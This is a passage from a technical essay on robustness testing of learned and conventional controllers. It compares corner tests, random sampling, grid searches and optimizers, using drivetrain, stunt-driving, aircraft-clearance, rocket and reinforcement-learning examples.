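| Target, 0 to 2 s (mm) | −6 | −15 | 30 |
| Target, 2 to 4 s (mm) | 23 | −15 | 30 |

Yonezawa and colleagues trained each of the two network-based controllers five times from different random seeds. They tested every trained version on 100 random drivetrains and at all 256 corners, for a total of 500 random runs and 1,280 corner runs per method. The model-based controller involves no training, so it has a single version.

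| Controller | Random: mean error | Random: standard deviation | Corners: mean error | Corners: standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based | 0.646 | 0.500 | 1.670 | 1.311 |
| Combined | 0.700 | 0.313 | 1.091 | 0.410 |
| Learned | 0.950 | 0.339 | 1.478 | 0.663 |
| No control | 2.033 | 1.209 | 3.600 | 1.711 |

The model-based controller dropped from first place to last, and the combined controller moved up to first. The learned controller ranked below the combined one in both tests.

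All the errors are larger at the corners, even without control, partly because the target levels are extreme there too. Dividing each error by the error without control helps distinguish a harder task from a failing controller. By this measure, only the model-based controller did worse at the corners, where its mean error was 46% of the uncontrolled error, compared with 32% on random drivetrains. The combined controller's relative error fell from 34% on random drivetrains to 30% at the corners, and the learned controller's fell from 47% to 41%.

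The model-based controller's lead over the combined one on random drivetrains is 0.054, which sampling noise could explain. With 100 draws and a standard deviation of 0.500, the standard error of the model-based mean is 0.050. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) reports another test on 100 random drivetrains with the same ranges. The model-based controller is apparently the same too, since its error on the nominal drivetrain is 0.5890 in both studies. Its mean error in that test was 0.715, and the difference between its two means is larger than its lead over the combined controller. The corner test has no sampling noise because it includes every corner, and the combined controller leads there by 0.579.

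### The warning in the standard deviation

In the random test, the model-based controller's standard deviation was 60% larger than the combined controller's, even though the combined figure also includes differences between the five trained versions. Yonezawa and colleagues connect this larger spread with the poor results at the corners.

A score that penalizes variation would have changed the ranking by mean without any new runs. Adding one standard deviation to the mean gives 1.01 for the combined controller, 1.15 for the model-based one and 1.29 for the learned one. Adding only 0.3 standard deviations would still put the combined controller first.

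Random draws rarely land near a corner, where all eight quantities are extreme. But a controller may fail when only two or three are extreme, and such draws are fairly common. For example, about 6% of uniform draws have both masses in the lowest quarter of their ranges.

A small standard deviation is weak evidence that a controller is safe. In their 2025 study of the combined controller, Yonezawa and colleagues varied the two masses, the gap and the targets, with narrower target ranges. On 100 random drivetrains, the model-based controller had a mean error of 0.926 with a standard deviation of 0.171, and the combined controller had a mean error of 0.921 with a standard deviation of 0.158. But the model-based controller had an error of 3.33 in a separate run with both masses at their lower limits, the targets at opposite extremes and the gap at its nominal value.

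None of the 100 draws can have been this bad. In any set of n numbers, no value lies more than √(n−1) standard deviations from the mean. For 100 draws with a mean of 0.926 and a standard deviation of 0.171, the maximum is therefore at most 2.63. If the draws covered the full training ranges, the sample missed a much worse condition in the same box, and its standard deviation did not indicate that such a condition existed.

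### Two corners with opposite verdicts

The 2026 study gives separate results for two of the 256 corners. At the light corner, both masses are at their lower limits, the gap is at its widest, and the target jumps from −15 to 30 mm. At the heavy corner, both masses are at their upper limits, the gap is at its narrowest, and the target drops from 30 to −15 mm. Each of the three damping values is also at opposite limits in the two corners.

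| Controller | Error at the light corner | Error at the heavy corner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based | 3.38 | 1.49 |
| Combined | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| Learned | 1.36 | 2.60 |
| No control | 4.12 | 6.40 |

The model-based controller removes 77% of the uncontrolled error at the heavy corner but only 18% at the light corner, where the combined controller's error is about a third of the model-based controller's. A tester who tried only the heavy corner would choose the model-based controller. The learned controller's result also depends on the training run. At the heavy corner, its five versions had a standard deviation of 1.02, compared with 0.18 for the combined controller.

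Testing both corners is better, but it still leaves out most combinations. Each of the eight quantities appears once at each limit, but neither corner has a light actuator with a heavy body. Yonezawa and colleagues tested that combination in 2025 with the widest gap, sensor noise and added friction. The model-based controller had an error of 6.17, about twice the 3.12 without any control, while the combined controller had an error of 0.84. The masses alone don't explain the model-based controller's failure, because its error was only 1.35 in a run with the same masses, a nominal gap and no noise or added friction, even though the target jump was larger.

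*Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* gives the model-based controller's error at three more corners. Two of them are the light and heavy corners with the damping on both sides of the intermediate part switched to the opposite limit. This hardly changes the error, which goes from 3.38 to 3.35 at the light corner and stays at 1.49 at the heavy one. The third corner combines a light body with a heavy actuator, and the error there is 1.50.

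These results suggest that actuator mass matters much more than damping. This makes physical sense because the same push accelerates an actuator of half the mass twice as fast, so a controller designed for the nominal mass overcorrects. If those two damping values have as little effect at every corner, the 256 corners form 64 groups of four nearly identical results. But these comparisons changed both values together, so their effects may have canceled out.

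### What the corner averages leave open

Yonezawa and colleagues don't report the maximum error over the 256 corners. The highest error they give for the model-based controller is 3.38, at the light corner, but other corners may have higher errors.

The published figures put only loose limits on each controller's highest corner error. By the √(n−1) rule, it is between 3.38 and 22.6 for the model-based controller and between 1.65 and 15.8 for the combined controller. Values near the upper limits are implausible, because almost all the other errors would have to be equal. The combined controller probably has the lower maximum, but its lower mean and standard deviation don't prove it.

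Very different sets of errors can have the same mean and standard deviation. If half the corners had an error of 0.36 and half had 2.98, the mean would be 1.67 and the standard deviation 1.31, as in the table. Both figures would be the same if 240 corners had an error of 1.33 and the other 16 had 6.74. An engineer might accept the first set and reject the second. Publishing the highest error for each controller would have required no additional simulation.

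The corner average also includes some fairly easy tasks. At 128 of the 256 corners, the two target levels are the same, so no jump after two seconds sends the actuator back across the gap. These corners count as much as the other 128, where the target jumps by 45 mm.

The average also doesn't account for how likely each corner is. Passengers and cargo can change a car's mass considerably, and gaps widen with age. It is harder to see why an actuator would lose half its mass, yet the model-based controller's worst reported results all involve a light actuator. In their 2025 work on controller tuning, Yonezawa and colleagues changed ten drivetrain parameters by only 10% each, a figure based on variation in real vehicles. An H₂ controller with different tuning and no allowance for the gap had an error of 1.760 before the change and 1.765 after it. This result covers a single combination of changes,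 so it doesn't show that the controller is safe throughout the smaller box. But it suggests that whether an engineer needs the added network could depend on the choice of 10% or 50%.

The corner test also leaves the interior of the box untested, and the random test samples it at only 100 points.

### On the test bench

Yonezawa and colleagues then ran all three controllers on a physical test bench, with no further training or tuning. A linear motor drives three connected masses, and a space between leaf springs serves as the gap. One case used a 5 mm gap. The other used a different target and a 7.5 mm gap, the upper limit of the box.

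| Controller | Error with 5 mm gap | Error with 7.5 mm gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Combined | 0.234 | 0.361 |
| Learned | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| No control | 0.739 | 1.119 |

The combined controller came first, the model-based one second and the learned one third in both cases. This order differs from both rankings in simulation. The combined controller's lead over the model-based one was 11% with the smaller gap and 2% with the larger one. The study gives no spread over repeated runs of the model-based controller, so the 2% lead may be too small to be meaningful.

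The experiments confirm that the trained networks work on real hardware. In the measured motor command, as in simulation, the network's output opposes the model-based part while the actuator crosses the gap. But Yonezawa and colleagues report no change to either mass, so the experiments didn't cover the light actuator that caused the largest errors in simulation. The 7.5 mm case puts the gap at its limit, but a corner would need all eight quantities at their limits.

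The bench's parameters may fall outside the tested ranges. *Active vibration control of automobile drivetrain with backlash* (Yonezawa, Kajiwara and colleagues, 2021) describes a bench with the same layout and the same three masses, but gives the damping on the body as 0.3 N·s/m, twice the upper limit in the 2026 study. It gives the stiffness of the spring at the gap as 27,000 N/m, about half the value in the later simulations, and stiffness is not one of the eight varied quantities. The hardware may have changed since 2021, or later measurements may have corrected these values.

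The combined controller also overshot the target more on the bench than in simulation. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect this happened because the actuator had extra friction and the springs' force wasn't proportional to their stretch. Neither the random sample nor the 256 corners included these effects.

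## A complete grid against a search that starts at the corners

The drivetrain tests covered the 256 corners of the parameter box but almost none of its interior, so nobody knows what they missed. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) ran a stunt-driving controller in simulation at all 1,152 points of a grid. They then used the recorded results to determine what a search starting at the corners would have found and how many trials it would have needed.

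### The maneuver and its controller

In a J-turn, a car reverses, spins 180° while still moving in the same direction, and drives off forward. Engineers study such maneuvers because a car that is too close to an obstacle to brake in time may still be able to steer around it. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulates emergencies at a T-junction. Evasive steering avoided a collision in 81% of cases and reduced the mean impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone.

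The J-turn controller, G-Maneuver, follows a schedule with five phases: the car accelerates in reverse, steers at full lock, counter-steers, accelerates forward and brakes. The commands stay constant within each phase, so success depends mainly on when the controller switches from one phase to the next. Two thresholds matter most:

- The speed threshold is the reverse speed at which the car stops accelerating and starts to steer.
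- The heading threshold is the angle the car has turned through when it starts to counter-steer.

The schedule comes from a method described in *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) and developed in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Agents based on a large language model propose a schedule, run it and revise the commands after each trial. A trial succeeded if the car's turn was within 10° of 180°. The success rate was 90.11% for a sedan and 70.57% for a sports coupe. According to Chandra Shekar and colleagues, all these trials were on dry asphalt and began from the same starting state.

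### Six dimensions, 1,152 trials

| Dimension | Values | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | clear, cloudy, fog, rain | road friction (0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.6) |
| Wait before the maneuver | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | how settled the car is after the simulator places it on the road |
| Speed threshold | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | the controller's schedule |
| Heading threshold | 75°, 90°, 105° | the controller's schedule |
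| Time of day | day, night | lighting |
| Follow time | 0, 5, 10 s | how long the run continues after the maneuver |

Friction is the only physical parameter here in the sense used so far. The two thresholds belong to the controller, so the grid tests twelve schedules under 96 conditions each. The researchers included time of day and follow time to check their setup, since neither should affect the maneuver. Acceptance hardly varied with either (for example, it was 16.8% by day and 17.0% at night), so the grid effectively has 192 distinct combinations with six trials each.

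A trial has to meet two requirements:

- **Completion:** the car turns through 180°, give or take 10°, while the J-turn controller is active.
- **Recoverability:** during the last half second, the car rotates at no more than 20° per second, and its sideslip, the angle between where it points and where it is going, is at most 15°.

The first requirement uses the same tolerance as the original trials. The second is new, because the training objective scored the final heading but not whether the car had stopped spinning or sliding.

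The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%) and also met the second requirement in 195 of those (16.9% of all trials). It turned too far in 271 trials and too little in 666, including 299 in which it turned less than 30°. Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that the policy is reliable only under the conditions in which it was developed.

The acceptance rates they give for each pair of thresholds suggest a narrower conclusion:

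| Speed threshold | Accepted trials, out of 288 | Heading thresholds with any accepted trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s | 42 | 75° |
| 10 m/s | 139 | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| 14 m/s | 12 | 75° |
| 18 m/s | 2 | 75° |

Six of the twelve schedules, making up half the grid, never succeeded, so the overall success rate could not have exceeded 50%. The best schedule, with a speed threshold of 10 m/s, passed 54 of its 96 trials. Every schedule failed all its trials with a 0.5-second wait. Excluding those 24 trials, the best schedule passed 54 of 72. Fog was present in 18 of those 72 trials, and only 14 fog trials passed across all schedules. The best schedule therefore passed at least 40, and possibly all, of its 54 trials with longer waits and no fog.

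A good schedule may thus be about as reliable in ordinary conditions as the original 90.11% suggests. The 16.9% depends heavily on how many poor schedules the grid contains. Chandra Shekar and colleagues don't state which thresholds the policy had learned, so their results don't show how far the learned schedule's success rate fell.

### What the corners alone would show

Weather has no natural order, so the researchers paired each of the four weather conditions with every combination of the lowest and highest values of the other five dimensions. This gives 4 × 2⁵ = 128 corners.

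Half of the 128 corners have the 0.5-second wait, and all 64 fail. The other 64 have a 6.5-second wait and divide equally among four schedules. Those with a heading threshold of 105° fail at both 6 and 18 m/s. At 18 m/s and 75°, the search tested 32 points, the same as the number of corners with that schedule across both waits, and all failed. Only the 16 corners with 6 m/s, 75° and the long wait remain, so at most 12.5% of the corners pass.

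The corner set therefore shows that the controller is fragile with a ninth of the trials. But no corner uses 10 m/s, the speed threshold used in 139 of the 195 accepted trials. An engineer who saw only the corners would conclude that the car must start its turn slowly and counter-steer early. The schedule with 6 m/s and 75° passes in 43.8% of its trials, while the best schedule passes in 56.2%.

This result is consistent with the earlier proof about corners. The acceptance rates have no interior dip along either threshold, so the worst schedule had to include a corner, and it does. The highest acceptance rate, however, can occur anywhere along a curve without a dip. For example, with heading thresholds of 90° and 105°, acceptance is zero at 6 m/s, positive at 10 m/s, and zero again at 14 and 18 m/s.

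A random sample of 128 points from the same grid would be more useful for finding where the controller works. On average, about 22 of the points would pass, including 15 with a threshold of 10 m/s. The sample would also give an estimate of the overall acceptance rate, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Why one threshold at a time isn't enough

A higher heading threshold helps at 10 m/s but prevents success at 6 m/s. Perhaps a slow car stops rotating before it reaches the larger angle, so the next phase never begins.

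Suppose an engineer starts with 6 m/s and 75°, the schedule that performs best at the corners, and changes one threshold at a time. Raising the heading threshold to 90° or 105° cuts acceptance from 43.8% to zero. Raising the speed threshold to 10 m/s instead cuts acceptance to 37.5%, the lowest of the three rates at that speed. Each change makes the result worse, so the engineer stops without reaching the best schedule, which requires changing both thresholds.

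Starting in the middle, at 14 m/s and 90°, doesn't solve the problem. Sweeping the speed threshold correctly identifies 10 m/s as the best value, but sweeping the heading threshold at 14 m/s shows that only 75° ever works. Combining these two values gives 10 m/s and 75°, the weakest schedule at that speed threshold.

Averaging over all speeds is also misleading. On average, a heading threshold of 75° has the highest acceptance rate, 24% compared with 13% or 14% for the other two thresholds, because it is the only one that works at all at 6, 14 and 18 m/s. But it is a poor choice if the speed is already set at 10 m/s.

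Changing one parameter at a time from a central point never reaches a corner, as *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) also describes. In the J-turn grid, this method can miss the best interior point too.

### The four search stages

Chandra Shekar and colleagues wanted to find the failure boundary without running the whole grid. They took the idea of starting at the corners from linear programming, where a linear objective over a region with flat sides always has an optimum at a corner. Acceptance of a J-turn isn't linear, but they expected extreme values to cause most failures. Their search has four stages:

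1. **Corners (128 trials).** Test all the combinations described above.
2. **Edge bisection (60 trials).** If two tested points differ in only one dimension and one passes while the other fails, test a point halfway between them. Repeat until the pass and the failure are neighbors on the grid.
3. **Interior probes (32 trials).** Test the middle values of each dimension, in case something happens inside the box that the corners don't reveal.
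4. **Tracing accepted regions (411 trials).** Test every untested neighbor of each accepted point, until tested points surround every accepted one.

The second and fourth stages repeat until they add no new points. Bisection alone would not be enough, because it never tests anything between two points with the same result. With a heading threshold of 105°, for example, the corners at 6 and 18 m/s both fail, so bisection would never test the successful schedule at 10 m/s. The search has to reach that schedule from an accepted neighbor.

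The search stopped after 631 trials, 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted trials. A random sample of the same size would find about 107. The search used almost two thirds of its trials for tracing, which maps where the controller works.

The 14 trials the search missed are the only accepted ones in two sparse regions, both with a heading threshold of 75°. Twelve have a speed threshold of 14 m/s and two have 18 m/s. The interior probes could not reach either region because they all used 90°. The search tested 36 of the 96 points with 14 m/s and 75°, and all of them failed. If it had picked those 36 at random, they would all fail only about once in 450 attempts, so the successes must be concentrated in conditions the search didn't visit. A random sample of 128 points from the whole grid would have an 81% chance of including at least one of the 14.

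Focusing on the boundary can cause similar problems. In one test from *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), two methods that sampled near their current estimate of a boundary missed entire sections of it. By one measure of distance from the true boundary, they did worse than random sampling.

The region at 18 m/s may not be worth finding, though. Each distinct condition has six trials, and only two trials passed in the whole region, so every condition there failed at least four of its six trials. CARLA can also give different results for identical runs. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, repeated one driving test five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes, with scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision. The J-turn trials involve no other vehicles or obstacles, so they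 may be more repeatable, but a single pass is still weak evidence that a condition is safe.

### Measuring what the search covered

One of the J-turn study's two measures of coverage is the Scenario Coverage Index, introduced in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2026). The index is a weighted average of the share of values tested in each dimension, and it ignores combinations of values. In that paper, more than 1,000 traffic scenarios reached the maximum of 1.0 in a space with 15,120 combinations. In the J-turn grid, four well-chosen trials would reach 1.0, because no dimension has more than four values.

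The other measure, boundary coverage, is the share of the failure boundary that the search tested. The boundary is every accepted point with at least one rejected neighbor. All 195 accepted points qualify, so each condition in which the controller worked was one grid step from a failure. The search tested 181 of them, so boundary coverage is 92.8%. This measure does show that the search missed something, but calculating it requires results for the whole grid, which someone using the search to save trials wouldn't have.

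A complete grid can miss kinds of failure because one test per cell doesn't show everything that can happen inside that cell. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) describes a test run that covered all 5,075 cells of a grid and still missed four failure patterns.

### How the acceptance rule changes the winner

The simulation software for the J-turn trials also had a built-in score, based on the change in heading over the whole run, including the time after the J-turn controller had handed over control. A run passed if the turn was within 25° of 180° and the simulator reported no collision.

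By this score, the best schedule was 18 m/s with 105°, which succeeded in 54.2% of its 96 trials but failed all of them under the researchers' own rule. The car typically turned 158° during the maneuver and reached 180° only by coasting afterward. Both thresholds are at their upper limits, so this schedule is in the corner set, unlike the 10 m/s schedules that actually work.

The built-in score and the researchers' stricter rule disagree on 191 trials, although their totals differ by only 39. The built-in score counted 156 successes and the stricter rule counted 195, but only 80 trials passed both. The 76 trials that passed only the built-in score either didn't complete the turn in time or ended it unsettled. The built-in score rejected 115 trials that the stricter rule accepted, 73 because of collision reports from resetting the scene and 42 because the heading drifted after the maneuver.

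Bulat and colleagues found a similar problem with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies progress along a route by a penalty for infractions. In one test, two parked cars left too little room to pass safely, so the right decision was to stop. The driving system SimLingo hit the cars in all 12 runs and had a mean score of 52.2, while the three systems that stopped every time scored between 37.8 and 40.6. Testing under more conditions would not fix such a ranking, because the score rewards the wrong behavior.

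### Fog and other doubtful conditions

Acceptance was 20.1% in clear and cloudy weather, 22.6% in rain and 4.9% in fog. The fog trials also started differently, with the car already rolling at 0.49 m/s, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the fog from that of the initial speed. Friction probably doesn't explain the low rate, because the value for fog, 0.85, lies between those for rain and clear weather, where the controller did much better.

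The results for rain don't show a clear effect of friction either. The difference from clear weather is seven trials out of 288, well within chance. According to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing simulated scenarios, CARLA's settings for clouds, rain and puddles affect only camera images. A tester has to change tire friction separately, and CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* shows how to do this for each wheel. The J-turn study lists a friction value for each type of weather but doesn't describe how the researchers applied it.

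The failures after a 0.5-second wait may also come from the simulator. The researchers think the car was probably still settling on its suspension after the software placed it on the road, which wouldn't happen to a real car. Trials with this wait make up a quarter of the grid. Without them, acceptance rises from 16.9% to 22.6%, and without the fog trials as well, to 27.9%.

### Two runs in a parking lot

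Real stunt tests are dangerous, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues used the simulation to choose a region where they expected the maneuver to succeed. They then performed two J-turns with an automated Mini Cooper at about 6 m/s. The car turned 179.3° and 170.7°, both within the 10° tolerance, and remained stable.

Other measurements exposed errors in the simulator. In accepted simulated trials, peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 m/s², although tires on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can produce only about 8.8 m/s². The real car peaked at 1.55 and 4.88 m/s², yet its body leaned eight to eleven times as far as the simulated car's. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. Numerical errors may contribute, since *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025) warns of noise and drift in CARLA's acceleration readings.

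The acceptance rule uses neither acceleration nor lean, so these errors don't directly invalidate the map of accepted trials. But faulty suspension or tire forces could also change how far a car spins. In *R-CARLA* (2025), a go-kart's simulated lap time differed from the real one by 5.48 seconds with CARLA's own vehicle dynamics and by 1.03 seconds with replacement dynamics.

Peak sideslip was 87.6° on the real car and about 85° in simulation, but this apparent match adds little to the evidence from the heading itself. The researchers calculated the real value from the car's change in heading and folded it into a range from −90° to 90°, so any spin well past 90° would give a peak close to 90°.

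Two successes in two runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate under those conditions is above 22%. Both runs took place where the simulation predicted that the maneuver could succeed, so they don't test its predictions of failure.

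## Searching for the worst condition

The J-turn search used earlier results to choose its next trials, but only from the 1,152 points of a grid. An optimizer can choose any point in the parameter box. It runs the system under a few conditions, moves toward those with the worst results, and stops when it finds nothing worse or the budget runs out. Aircraft engineers compared optimizers with corner tests on conventional controllers, and researchers now use similar searches on learned policies.

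### Clearing an aircraft for flight

Before a new aircraft flies, its manufacturer has to show that the control system is safe at every speed and altitude, even if the estimates of the aircraft's mass, balance and aerodynamics are somewhat wrong. Engineers call this clearance. The traditional method uses a grid of flight conditions and, at each grid point, tests every combination of the minimum and maximum values of the uncertain parameters. In 1999 GARTEUR, a European group for aeronautical research, started a project to find better methods.

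As part of that project, Varga's *Optimisation-Based Clearance* compared corner tests with optimization on a simulated aircraft. The comparison covered eight combinations of speed and altitude, each with up to 51 angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). It used a small set of five or six uncertain parameters and a full set of nine or fifteen, depending on whether the test concerned pitching or sideways motion. The optimizer followed the slope of a safety margin toward lower values.

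| Requirement | Corners, small set | Optimizer, small set | Optimizer, full set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability margin, sideways motion | 22,710 | 19,220 | 49,596 |
| Stability, pitching motion | 11,382 | 15,060 | 34,496 |
| Stability, sideways motion | 22,710 | 9,628 | 25,159 |
| Resistance to pilot-induced oscillation, sideways motion | 22,710 | 24,354 | 68,810 |

The numbers are evaluations of the aircraft model. With the small sets, the two methods cleared almost the same flight conditions, and the optimizer did not always need fewer evaluations. With the full sets, the optimizer found many unsafe conditions that both methods had cleared with the small sets. At one combination of speed and altitude, for example, both had found the aircraft resistant to pilot-induced oscillation at all angles of attack from −2° to 12°. When all fifteen parameters varied, that range shrank to −2°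 to 0°.

The corner tests had therefore missed failures mainly because they left out parameters, not because the worst case lay inside the box. Fifteen parameters have 512 times as many corners as six. The stability-margin test took seven hours on Varga's computer with six parameters, so it would have taken about five months with fifteen, compared with 15 hours for the optimizer.

On the oscillation requirement, optimization methods that follow the slope sometimes did worse than testing the corners. Varga attributes this partly to noise in the calculation. The computed phase angle occasionally jumped by 360°, making the scores completely wrong and the slopes misleading. A slower search that doesn't use slopes gave the best results for pitching motion. Returns from simulated robots are also noisy and can drop suddenly when the robot falls, so the same problem is likely when testing learned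 policies.

### The right corner at the wrong speed

In *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, a follow-up to the GARTEUR project, Forssell and Hydén tested a controller meant to keep a fighter aircraft within its limits during violent stick movements. They searched for the highest angle of attack while varying speed, altitude and five uncertain parameters. Their traditional test used five speeds, six altitudes and the extreme values of the five parameters.

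They compared this test with two optimizers. A genetic algorithm starts with a random population of conditions, favors those with the worst results, and creates new conditions by mixing the values of two old ones or changing one. Simulated annealing moves from one condition to another and sometimes accepts a less dangerous one so that it can leave a local peak, but it does so less often as the search continues.

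| Method | Highest angle of attack | Speed (Mach) | Altitude | Simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid and extreme values | 30.1° | 0.40 | 3,000 m | 2,160 |
| Genetic algorithm | 33.3° | 0.44 | 2,231 m | 737 |
| Simulated annealing | 33.2° | 0.45 | 2,170 m | 392 |

Both optimizers found a worse condition than the traditional test did, with far fewer simulations. Forssell and Hydén point out that it lay between the grid points, though this is true only of its speed and altitude. The genetic algorithm put all five uncertain parameters at their limits, in exactly the combination that the traditional test had identified, and simulated annealing came within 5% of it. The traditional test had therefore found the right corner of the uncertain parameters, but its grid over speed and altitude was too coarse. Testing the corners of speed and altitude as well would not have helped, because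 the worst flight condition was inside the range of both.

The researchers then let 14 parameters vary along with speed and altitude. Simulated annealing reached 38.0° after 716 simulations, whereas testing every corner at all 30 flight conditions would have required 491,520, or nearly four months at the rate of the smaller grid. They found that an error in the speed sensor had the largest influence.

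The 38.0° is a lower bound on the true maximum. The search left several parameters well inside their ranges, including one at a tenth of its limit. These parameters may hardly matter, or the search may have stopped before it found their worst values. Forssell and Hydén acknowledge that neither optimizer is guaranteed to find the global maximum.

The search can also include the pilot's commands. Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite searched for the worst stick movements and parameters together in *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*. According to *Flight control law clearance using worst case inputs*, the worst input to a linear aircraft model jumps between its minimum and maximum if the aircraft's motion has no limits. If speed or another state has a limit, the worst input may include intermediate values.

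### Rockets and computer chips

NASA engineers combine chosen extremes with random sampling. In *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, Hanson and Beard separate what the team will know about a finished rocket from what will still be uncertain on launch day. Engineers weigh the parts and test-fire liquid-fuel engines before launch, so they will know if a rocket is heavy and has weak engines, but the design still has to work for that rocket.

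For the Ares I rocket, engineers therefore created a "heavy/slow" model and a "light/fast" one, planned a trajectory for each, and drew the remaining uncertainties at random. If they had drawn everything at random in one test, the overall success rate could have been 99.865% even if the rate for the heavy rocket was much lower. They also needed a model with a slow first stage and a fast upper stage, because that combination produced the highest acceleration in upper-stage flight.

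These models are less extreme than corners. Suppose z is a quantity such as payload capacity, and x₁, …, x_N are independent parameters with standard deviations σ₁, …, σ_N. To a first approximation, the standard deviation of z is

σ_z = √( Σ (∂z/∂xᵢ · σᵢ)² ).

The engineers choose how extreme z should be, for example 2.782 standard deviations above its mean, which 99.73% of rockets don't exceed. They then look for the most probable combination of parameters that gives this z. With ten normally distributed parameters of equal influence, each has to move only 0.88 standard deviations. Moving all ten by 2.782 would put z at 8.8 standard deviations, and a rocket designed for that case would carry a lot of unnecessary weight. Stein, Thompson and colleagues describe a similar process for a later NASA rocket in *The Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Space Launch System Vehicle Design*.

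The number of random runs needed follows from the same order statistics as the sample-size rule for random testing. To show with 90% confidence that at least 99.865% of flights meet a requirement, Hanson and Beard require 1,705 runs if none fails, 2,880 if one does, or 11,410 if ten do.

Chip designers divide uncertainty in a similar way. Some manufacturing variation makes all transistors of one type on a chip faster or slower. Designers test for this at "process corners", such as slow transistors of one type with fast ones of the other, combined with extreme temperatures and supply voltages. Small differences between neighboring transistors are too numerous to test this way, so designers sample them at random, often while keeping the whole chip at a bad corner.

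### Searching the box for a learned policy

Genetic algorithms work on learned policies without modification, since they need only a score for each condition. A run is often expensive, however, and a surrogate model can reduce the number of runs. This is a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, that the tester fits to the results so far. For every untested θ it gives a predicted return μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ), which is large where there are few results nearby. The next test is at the θ with the lowest value of

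μ(θ) − κ·σ(θ),

where κ sets how strongly the search favors unexplored parts of the box. Suppose the model predicts 3,000 ± 100 under one condition and 3,400 ± 500 under another. With κ = 2 the values are 2,800 and 2,400, so the search tests the second condition although its predicted return is higher. It then refits the model and repeats the procedure. Since σ(θ) is usually large near the edges of the box, such a search often tests edges and corners early on.

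Both methods need a score that gets gradually worse on the way to a failure. The example policy in the section on random samples scores 0 in one small region near a corner and 1,000 everywhere else. Until a run lands in that region, all results are the same and give the search no direction. Flight engineers avoid this by scoring how close the aircraft came to a limit. For the Walker, a tester could record the torso's lowest height during an episode instead of only whether the Walker fell.

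Such a search is still needed when the average return is high. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes and reach human-level performance on average. By optimizing the maze layout, they found simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents, even ones with a very different network architecture, also failed in many of these mazes, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. They suspected that the usual distribution of mazes contains biases, which all agents trained on it would share.

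*ROBOGATE* (2026) applies a directed search to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. It varies eight quantities, including friction from 0.05 to 1.2 and object mass from 0.05 to 2.0 kg, and samples them in two stages, focusing on the boundary between success and failure. It samples friction and mass on logarithmic scales, which give low values more weight. The method distinguishes four kinds of failure: missing the object, losing grip, colliding and running out of time. Collisions count as safety violations with zero tolerance, while running out of time counts only as poor performance.

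Search results can also be used in training. IWOCS, the training method that Zouitine and colleagues propose in their work on static problems, repeatedly looks for the physics under which the current policy does worst and uses those physics to guide the search for a better policy. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) searches for the worst case in the same parameter space that it uses for training, so its test can reach any condition that might have occurred in training.

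### Predicting failures from earlier versions of the policy

When failures are very rare, even a good optimizer may find none to guide its search. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this by learning from weaker versions of the same policy. They tested a humanoid that had to stay on its feet and a car that had to follow a simulated racetrack without hitting a wall. They varied the humanoid's starting pose and the shape of the track, but the method works for any condition a tester can set, including mass and friction.

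A typical fully trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken about 300,000, so a random test of the same length would have produced only two or three falls, far too few to train a predictor. Early in training, however, the humanoid fell often, and the training program had recorded every starting pose and its outcome. The method uses these records in four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.
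2. Draw many random conditions and let the network rate them. This costs almost nothing because it requires no simulation.
3. Run the final policy under the condition with the highest predicted probability of failure.
4. If the policy succeeds, draw new conditions and repeat.

The table gives the median over five policies for each task:

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes, with predictor | Time, random | Time with predictor, including its training |
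| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

The median saving in episodes was a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The median saving in time was smaller, a factor of 27 for driving and 61 for the humanoid, because training the predictor took longer than the search itself.

The method assumes that the final policy fails in ways related to its earlier failures, though not necessarily under the same conditions. Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the conditions that had caused failures during training. This often worked better than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid, which had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell under others.

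### From directed samples to a failure rate

The search chose the most dangerous tracks, so finding a crash in five episodes doesn't mean that the car crashes in one run out of five. To estimate a failure rate, a tester has to know how much more often the search drew each condition than the original distribution would have.

Let ρ be the distribution for which the tester wants a failure rate, and q the distribution that the search actually draws from. Let Cₜ be 1 if run t fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n runs is

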